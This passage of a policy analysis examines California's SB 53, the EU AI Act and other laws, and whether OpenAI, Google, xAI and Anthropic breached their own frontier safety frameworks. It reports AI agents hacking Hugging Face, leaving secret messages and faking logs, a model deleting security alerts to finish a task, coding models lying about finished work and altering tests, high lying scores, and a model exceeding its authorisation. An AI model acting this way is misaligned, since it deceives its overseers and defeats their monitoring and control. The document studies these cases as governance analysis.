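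This is likely to be less harsh in practice than it sounds. The size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and only the Attorney General can sue, so a harmless slip may never reach a court. The developer can also write the missing defence into its own framework by promising "reasonable efforts" or reserving the right to depart from its procedures when circumstances require. An honest error may then not count as a failure to comply.

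Courts might reject a developer's most convenient readings of its own safety rules. SB 53 is to be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", but that instruction covers the act, and a judge could decide that it does not apply to a private company's document. The Code of Practice's rule of purposive interpretation leaves European signatories less room for such readings.

In the original Egret case, the framework promised only "thorough" tests, so the Attorney General would struggle to show that the developer had failed to comply with it. A false statement in the system card would make the case much easier. SB 53 is therefore easier to enforce against a developer that lies about a weak test than against one that describes a weak test vaguely.

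### What counts as a catastrophe, and as an incident

Nearly every duty in SB 53 depends on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
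- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Lost share value does not count as damage, and neither does harm from information that anyone could have found elsewhere in much the same form.

A "critical safety incident" is what a developer must report to Cal OES, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

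- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

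Three of the four require actual harm. Lawmakers added that condition late, and the committee's analysis lists it among the amendments they made to address opposition, along with dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

### Why the July break-in did not trigger the law

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody died and no injuries were reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A Cal OES spokesperson later told the site that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

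KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the incident fell outside the law because the law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Both claims overstate the law's limits. The fourth kind of incident in the statute requires no injury, and its exclusion is for evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer to get past its controls. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and KQED itself writes that they "were told to hack" but "were not told to leave the building".

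There is also some evidence of deception. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like a deceptive technique for subverting a developer's monitoring. METR published the finding in late August, after Snow testified.

The last condition is harder to meet, because someone would have to argue that the episode demonstrated a materially greater risk of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Hundreds of agents attacking another company without human direction is decent evidence of that. But the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test, and a cautious official could reasonably decide that this is far from a catastrophe. No court has ruled on the point. In December, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the office of Assemblymember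 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, still described it as "unclear" whether the attack had met the threshold. Bauer-Kahan chairs the Assembly committee that oversees the law.

The duty to report incidents is only one of several. A developer can be failing to follow its framework even if an incident falls below the reporting threshold. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the hack.

### The changes OpenAI asked for

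On August 21, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and it supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

OpenAI wanted the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls. It defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits this definition almost exactly, but the definition would not cover a model that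 disabled OpenAI's own monitoring without touching anyone else's systems.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, teased OpenAI about its earlier stance but welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports a more critical view from Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura argued that the new duties would burden smaller rivals more than OpenAI and could protect OpenAI from competition, though he accepted that they might be needed anyway. OpenAI made much the same point about small companies in 2025, when it was arguing for fewer state rules.

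The request came in the last days of the legislative session, which ended without a change to the incident rules. In September, Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) told state agencies to draft safety recommendations. The order also notes that he had just signed a law on certifying independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks. At an October hearing on SB 53, lawmakers promised a package of bills for the next session (Leathley, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, 2026).

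The agencies' recommendations, released on November 18, went well beyond OpenAI's request. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that they include baseline safety standards for all AI developers, independent testing during training, development and deployment, and wider incident reporting. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

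Bauer-Kahan introduced the first of the resulting bills, AB 1, on December 7. It would extend incident reporting to loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer and cut the normal deadline from 15 days to 24 hours. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it, and the state would assign embedded assessors to large developers. The bill would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly supports it. AB 1 keeps OpenAI's idea of covering models before release, but for now the 2025 wording remains the law.

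### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes duties that do not depend on what the developer has written, so a company that followed an inadequate framework of its own would still be breaking the law. The article applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

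These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, so in late 2026 a company can lawfully offer an older model that does not yet meet the duties its newer models must meet.

The terms "adequate" and "state of the art" are vague, and the Code of Practice is meant to specify what they require. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a signatory must write a framework, put it into practice and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. At least every 12 months, it must also assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, including any departures and the reasons for them. That record would be very useful for judging circumvention, because the company must explain any departures before anyone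 has accused it, but SB 53 requires nothing similar.

Before releasing a model, the signatory also sends the AI Office a report with its risk assessment and its reasons for going ahead. The chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. The signatory may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. It sets its own criteria for "acceptable", so in Europe, too, developers partly write their own minimum requirements, but the regulator can see and challenge the criteria. The public may see less than in California, because signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

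The code's incident rules are broader than California's. Deadlines for a first report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, even if nobody is hurt. An attack like the one in July would more likely be reportable under the code, although people could still dispute whether it applies to an unreleased model.

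When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole code. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

Signing the code is voluntary, and breaking it is not in itself an offence. Signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55. A company that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Commission has suggested that such a company compare its own measures with the code and explain the gaps, and has warned that it may face more requests for information. Meta, which did not sign, therefore has the same underlying duties as OpenAI, which did, though it must do more to show compliance and has more freedom in how it does so.

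### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have set a minimum standard by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. The amended act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. These duties begin on January 1, 2027, so no developer could have breached the act by the end of 2026.

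Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that lawmakers modelled the act on the California and New York laws. WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the act also creates new duties to report risks from models. The important addition is that an independent third party must audit each developer's safety practices every year. Edinger (2026) described this requirement in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, before the governor signed the bill.

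| Law | What the rules must contain | Outside check | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Ten subjects, with no required standard | The framework must describe the use of third parties, but no audit is compulsory | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's | No yearly audit | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Modelled on California and New York | Yearly independent audit | New duties to report risks from models |
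| EU, for signatories of the code | Four named risks, minimum testing practices and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable | Outside evaluation before release, with exceptions | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

An audit can make a self-written rule much harder to evade. An auditor who asked how many attempts Egret had at each challenge would have learned that the number had halved, even if the company had left this out of the system card. But an audit that only compares the company's conduct with its framework would expose breaches without raising the standard, so a company that promised "thorough" testing could still pass.

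### Should the law set the standard?

Dean Ball defends SB 53 on the grounds that AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to pick the right standards. He is not an enthusiast for AI regulation. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes him as a former White House adviser on AI and a "prominent" critic of SB 1047.

The argument is strong when the standard is technical. If California had written "ten attempts per challenge" into law for Heron, the developer might have wasted half its testing budget on Egret, because better tools could have made five attempts enough. Worse, ten attempts might have been far too few for a later model, and the developer could have cited the statute as proof that it had done enough.

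*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, makes a fuller case for the same design. Governments may entrench bad policy if they act too early, but waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by letting companies design their own practices while the state gathers evidence and checks their claims. Ball advised on the report. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* likewise argues that the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, and that frameworks and incident reports will give lawmakers the information they need to write better rules.

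The critics' best answer is that trusting companies now in order to learn from them later requires better evidence than SB 53 has produced. In the state's view, the most serious known incident of the law's first year did not have to be reported, and the public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators whom OpenAI had let in. Mission Local reports that those investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

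Supporters can reply that this is a fault in the definitions, which lawmakers could fix without prescribing any safety standard. *Trust but Verify* itself says California should ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The reply is fair, but the same politics that kept the law's requirements light also produced the faulty definitions. According to San Francisco Public Press, the bill was weakened twice in its last weeks, after discussions that included technology companies and the governor's office.

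The other objection is that enforcing self-written promises rewards vague ones, which better reporting would not fix. A developer that promises ten attempts and makes nine has broken the law in California, while one that promises "appropriate testing" and makes a single attempt may not have. This punishes the more careful company for being specific. Reputation and customer pressure may encourage specific promises, but neither has much effect on safeguards that outsiders can't see.

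Ball's argument is much weaker against a general minimum than against a detailed one. Article 55 requires adequate mitigation without specifying how many attempts a developer may allow, so what counts as "adequate" can change with the science. The drawback is that a developer may learn only afterwards that the regulator disagrees with its judgment, and the diesel cases show how long courts can argue over a definition that looked clear enough when legislators wrote it. That uncertainty seems worth accepting for risks on the scale that SB 53 describes, at least for the few companies with revenue above $500 million. OpenAI, where Ball now works, has moved in the same direction. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in August that he wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards.

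## Have developers released models in breach of their own rules?

A law that holds developers to their own rules works only if outsiders can tell when a developer has broken one. Critics have accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of releasing particular models in breach of their frameworks. The accusation against xAI looks right on the known facts, because its rule set a numerical limit and the model scored well over it. OpenAI appears to have relied on a narrow reading of its framework that fits the text poorly. Whether Google breached its framework depends on tests that outsiders have not seen, so they cannot tell from the public facts.

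The evidence is uneven. OpenAI's rule and system card are both public and detailed, but the figures for Google and xAI, and those companies' replies, come from Gallagher, whose organisation, The Midas Project, is one of the accusers.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: the rule and the release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists the associated risk and required safeguards for each capability threshold. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to carrying out attacks at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. For such a model, OpenAI requires strong security and, before external deployment, safeguards against misuse. It also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment".

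A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One that is good at hacking might break out of its sandbox or tamper with the software monitoring it. The last requirement therefore protects OpenAI, and everyone who depends on its other safeguards, from OpenAI's own model.

The dispute is about the phrase "in conjunction with" in the table's risk column. OpenAI warns there that a model that could bypass sandboxes or monitoring might, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, leave the company unable to track any of its other risks. Long-range autonomy means being able to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without a human directing it.

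OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers could use it immediately. OpenAI withheld full access through its API, which lets other software call the model automatically, and limited the most sensitive hacking uses to vetted security professionals.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the warning level on all three of the company's hacking tests.

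The card describes the safeguards against malicious customers at length. On misalignment, OpenAI wrote in section 5.2.1.5 that it had "recently realized" that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every High-cyber model in internal use needed misalignment safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only for those that also have long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but it also had no "robust evaluations and thresholding" for it and had relied on substitutes such as Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line.

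OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, but reviewed the activity after the fact. It conceded that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to support a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, though it thought the results suggested a low propensity for misalignment. OpenAI thus applied its High-cyber rule for the first time and narrowed it in the same document.

### The complaint and OpenAI's defence

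The Midas Project claimed within days that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53, which had been in force for about five weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers both sides. The watchdog argued that the High rating required misalignment safeguards, which OpenAI did not appear to have. It also argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. If the wording was unclear, the watchdog said, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

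Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it in time.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. A spokesperson said the model had been through the company's full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy in the substitute tests. The spokesperson said internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that judgment. In the reply Nolan reports, OpenAI disputed the watchdog's reading of the framework but did not deny that it was binding.

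### Which reading fits the text better?

OpenAI's reading has more support than its critics acknowledge. The phrase "in conjunction with" was in the framework from the start, so OpenAI did not add it later to justify this reading. OpenAI also explains in the framework that it chooses safeguards by working out how a risk could arise in a given deployment. If the risk requires both hacking skill and autonomy, a model with only one of them arguably doesn't need the safeguard.

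A second table in the framework helps a little more. It lists abilities that OpenAI was still researching, with a "potential response" to each. For long-range autonomy, the response is to require a safeguards report on misalignment if the model is also High or Critical in any tracked category. That requirement would be redundant for cyber if a High cyber rating already triggered misalignment safeguards by itself, but it would still matter for biology and AI self-improvement, which the entry also covers.

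The critics still have the better argument. OpenAI wrote conditions such as "large-scale" into the safeguard column, but none about autonomy. The phrase it relies on appears where the table explains the danger, and a required safeguard still applies when a developer believes that danger is absent.

The framework's appendix on misalignment is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists several claims a company could make to show that its safeguards are sufficient, the first of which is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". It suggests supporting this claim with evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way the threat model describes. OpenAI could therefore have argued in a Safeguards Report that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous, and supported the argument with tests. If a lack of autonomy removed the need for misalignment safeguards altogether,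 there would be little point in listing it as a way to satisfy the requirement.

Before anyone had a stake in the answer, an outside group, AI Lab Watch, interpreted the High cyber rule as the critics do. Its post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarised the rule as requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, adding "probably". The summary is good evidence that the critics' reading is the natural one, though the "probably" is slight evidence that the drafting left some doubt.

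In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz found the passage unambiguous and thought the policy it expressed was right. He reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who looked into the matter separately, was not convinced by OpenAI's explanations.

### Did the model lack long-range autonomy?

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed some basis for treating the model as not autonomous enough. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule that out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had not found it. He thinks a developer that cannot rule out long-range autonomy should also assume the model has it. OpenAI could answer that its framework set no threshold for long-range autonomy, but that is because OpenAI had not set one in the ten months since it listed the ability as a subject for research.

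Some results in the system card suggest considerable autonomy. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex 16 tries at each of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks and counted an attack as solved if any try succeeded. The model solved 12, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. Mowshowitz reports that it scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a version of the substitute test that OpenAI named, up from 64% for the previous Codex model.

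In one of the simulated attacks, the model set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the security system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI closed that loophole, the model kept trying similar methods without success. OpenAI called this "realistic but unintended tradecraft". It is also a small example of the risk that the framework's misalignment safeguards are meant to address, a model that can disable monitoring.

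Other results favour OpenAI. In a test by Irregular, a security company, the model solved none of the challenges that required planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. It did no better than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests of research engineering. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low but not zero rates of covert deceptive behaviour. The simulated attacks also began with an instruction from the testers, so they show that the model could carry out an attack but reveal little about whether it would start one on its own.

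On this evidence, GPT-5.3-Codex probably fell short of long-range autonomy as OpenAI defined it, but OpenAI had not shown this to the standard its own appendix suggests. The practical loss of protection may have been small. That would make the episode less serious, but it would not excuse a breach if the rule required the safeguards regardless.

It is also uncertain whether the internal use was "large-scale", because the framework does not define the term. OpenAI described its monitoring as a large system covering all internal Codex use with standard tools. It also said the Codex team had used early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its deployment. It would be hard to argue that use on this scale was too small to count.

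### Why this rule drew the complaint

The safeguards against malicious customers were not part of the watchdog's complaint, but their test results were hardly reassuring. OpenAI reports that hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, and found six that worked completely. The UK's AI Security Institute built one in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries at each request, that jailbreak worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests. In a deliberately hard test, a monitor for dangerous content caught 78% of users' messages and 89% of the model's replies.

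OpenAI judged that the jailbreaks should not delay the launch because its several layers of protection together reduced the risk enough. It may have been right, because users who get past one layer still face account monitoring and bans. The framework's rule on safeguards was less definite than the misalignment rule. It requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and leaves that judgment to OpenAI, so critics had no clear breach to point to.

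Almost all the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own system card, including the admission that its monitoring was inadequate. Mowshowitz, who believes OpenAI broke the law, concedes that the law in effect punishes the company for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. That honesty counts in OpenAI's favour on whether it misdescribed its safeguards. The card's introduction, where OpenAI writes of "activating the associated safeguards", might lead a reader to assume that all of them were in place, but OpenAI discloses in section 5.2.1.5 that they were not.

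On the four questions set out earlier, the rule's wording supports the critics, and the loss of protection is uncertain. OpenAI knew what its monitoring lacked, and it gave its reason on the day of release, but only after the rule had begun to be a burden. OpenAI appears to have read the rule narrowly and probably breached it as well. Whether the release was circumvention depends on how much protection the missing safeguards would have added, which only OpenAI can estimate.

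No regulator or court appears to have ruled on it. In February, the California Attorney General's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating. The investigation it later made public is about the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), it subpoenaed OpenAI in late September while monitoring the industry's compliance more broadly. The state sued OpenAI in November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of endangering the public through that attack, and the caption cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws.

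### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project made a second accusation against OpenAI, this time under the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI adopted in May to comply with the law. The framework covers the same four risks as the European code, and for three of them it describes tiers numbered one to three. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of the three models.

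OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its Preparedness Framework and published the results, but the watchdog said the framework contains no assessment of loss of control, the danger that received the most news coverage after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied, and said the newer document explained how its practices match the law's requirements.

This accusation is harder to assess than the first. In the newer framework, OpenAI promises to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers", and it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It could cite either phrase to explain a missing tier. A tier missing from a system card may also have been assigned internally. If OpenAI has dated records of assigning the tiers, the remaining question is whether it had to publish them. Without such records, it would have to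 explain why assigning tiers was impracticable for three releases in a row.

### Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning about difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with symbolic puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary model, Gemini 3 Pro.

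The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the existing Gemini 3 Pro model, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the watchdog asked again, Google added that it had done further safety evaluations and that these had confirmed the launch was safe. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If so, the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited the evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro.

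The jump in the score does not prove that the model was new, because the same model can score much higher when it reasons for longer. Gallagher compares Deep Think with ordinary Gemini 3 Pro, which mixes the effect of extra reasoning with any change in the model. A model could also get much better at ARC-AGI-2's puzzles without becoming more useful to someone building a weapon, although a large gain in general reasoning is a good reason to check for dangerous abilities.

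Google's first answer is a weak defense under its own rule, because the quoted wording depends on whether performance increased materially, whatever the cause. A score nearly three times as high looks material. If extra reasoning time caused the gain, testers would need to give the model the same extra time on the dangerous tasks, and an evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro without it would not be enough.

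The second answer therefore matters most. If Google ran suitable tests on the updated Deep Think before launch, it may have fully followed the rule and only handled the publicity badly. If the additional tests were brief, came after the launch or left out the dangers in the framework, it probably broke the rule. In the reply Gallagher reports, Google did not say when it ran the additional tests or what they covered. Mowshowitz called the release "rather unacceptable" because it came with no discussion of safety at all. That is a failure of disclosure, but it does not show that Google skipped the testing.

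If Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's statement that it ran on Gemini 3 Pro was false, whatever tests the company had done. Google would also appear to have treated a new model as an old one. The release of Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later is some evidence that Deep Think was already using it, but companies often develop closely related models side by side. The public facts are not enough to settle the question.

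### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's rule was much simpler. As Gallagher reports it, the August 2025 framework set a limit of 50% lying on the MASK test, which establishes what a model believes and then puts it under pressure to say something else. xAI used the result as a measure of the risk of losing control of a model, since people cannot easily supervise a system that deceives them.

A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% on MASK, nearly 22 percentage points over the limit. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

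The Information reported in autumn 2025 that, according to xAI's documents, the release violated the company's policy. AI Lab Watch had pointed out the violation. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, accused xAI of breaking the policy and of "trying to do so quietly".

xAI's explanation has some sense in it. MASK tests what a model tells people under pressure, and a model that mostly edits software may rarely be in that position. A company might reasonably decide that such a model needs a different test. But coding models report on their own work, and their users rely on those reports. One programmer whom Mowshowitz quotes, describing a project with GPT-5.3-Codex, complained that it would "lie about finishing work" and alter tests so that they passed, as other models do. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is greater for models that act on computers than for those that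 only talk, which makes a coding model an odd one to exempt.

More importantly, the rule as she reports it has no exception for coding models. Claiming one for a model released a week after the August framework looks like xAI setting its rule aside the first time it applied. xAI could still clear itself by pointing to wording in the framework that limited the rule to general-purpose assistants. Without such wording, this is a breach, and the clearest of the three. It is probably also circumvention, because xAI had the score and released the model anyway.

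xAI's release broke a public promise, but it almost certainly did not breach SB 53, which Newsom signed a month later. California had no law at the time requiring xAI to keep such a promise.

The evidence does not support listing a later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, as a breach, though it came very close to the same limit. Gallagher gives it "an honesty rate of 49%", which could mean the share of lies or the share of honest answers. The threshold limits lying, so the model would pass if it lied 49% of the time, but fail if only 49% of its answers were honest and the rest were lies. Gallagher describes the score as just below the threshold, which suggests that she meant the rate of lying. Even then, the result is only one point inside the limit and could easily land outside it if xAI ran the test again.

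### A release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI also held back a model in late September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*), meaning that it was liable to do things nobody had asked or permitted it to do. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News) also describes the decision as OpenAI's own.

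This is evidence that a safety standard can stop a release at a company under heavy competitive pressure. OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following month, and it gave up the revenue and attention that a new flagship model brings. It did this over a kind of problem it had treated as less urgent in February. GPT-5.3-Codex had no limit to exceed because OpenAI had not settled how much autonomy would be too much, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of OpenAI's standard for staying within instructions.

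The case is weaker evidence that published rules work, because OpenAI's quoted explanation refers to a "bar" without naming a threshold in either of its frameworks. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a written rule required the decision or managers used their discretion. Discretion can produce a good result, but if that is what managers used, outsiders would have had no rule to hold OpenAI to had the decision gone the other way.

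California was already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents had gone far outside their authorised task, and the state served its subpoena within a day or so of the cancellation becoming public. Releasing a model with a known weakness in the same area would have been a serious legal and commercial risk. OpenAI's safety reason may still have been sincere, but the cancellation is weak evidence of what the company would do with a similar result when under less pressure.

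## Is rewriting a safety rule a way of circumventing it?

OpenAI narrowed its rule on misalignment safeguards in the system card for a model the rule applied to, and the timing made the change look like an excuse. If it had rewritten the rule a few months earlier, it could have released the same model with the same safeguards missing without breaking a promise. Other developers could also rewrite their rules before a release, since all twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for updates.

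Developers also have good reasons to revise their rules. Tests become outdated as models improve, and some early rules turn out to be mistaken. Anthropic's first policy automatically required stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain ability to copy itself and operate independently. In October 2024 the company decided that this level of ability did not call for them, and made the threshold a trigger for further testing instead. It also dropped a fixed rule on how much computing power to use for elicitation, because specific methods become outdated. Both changes made the written policy less strict, but a company that cared only about safety might have made them too.

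Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is harder to judge, because the company dropped its best-known promise but did so openly and gave serious reasons.

### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic used to group its safeguards into numbered sets called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, the strictest set it had specified in detail, was meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model's weights. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic said that if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not provide, even with stopgaps, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, depending on which protection was missing. It would also "pause training" of any new model that was at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

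A footnote qualified the promise by saying that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. According to GovAI, the 2023 version had reserved this exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic broadened the wording in the second version.

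The promise to pause was therefore always conditional, though many people did not understand it that way. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the internet forum LessWrong, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had himself tied to his ship's mast so that he could not give in to the Sirens.

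### A second document for the law

In December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. Anthropic said this would be its framework under the law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice.

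Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the policy because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She thinks Anthropic treated the law "as an exercise in minimizing its commitments". Anthropic can reasonably reply that a company that can be fined for missing any promise will hesitate to put its ambitions in a legal document, and that a voluntary policy lets it set goals it can't guarantee it will meet.

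Still, the arrangement left the pause commitment outside the law's scope. When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". About two months later, it dropped the pause commitment and publicly explained why. SB 53 apparently did not require that explanation, because the law requires a company to publish and justify changes within 30 days only for the framework it maintains under the law.

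### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated the measures it will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections, but security strong enough to resist state-backed attackers became a recommendation, as did making a strong argument that its most advanced models will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic replaced the pause with a promise of regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it will grade itself on but does not regard as "hard commitments".

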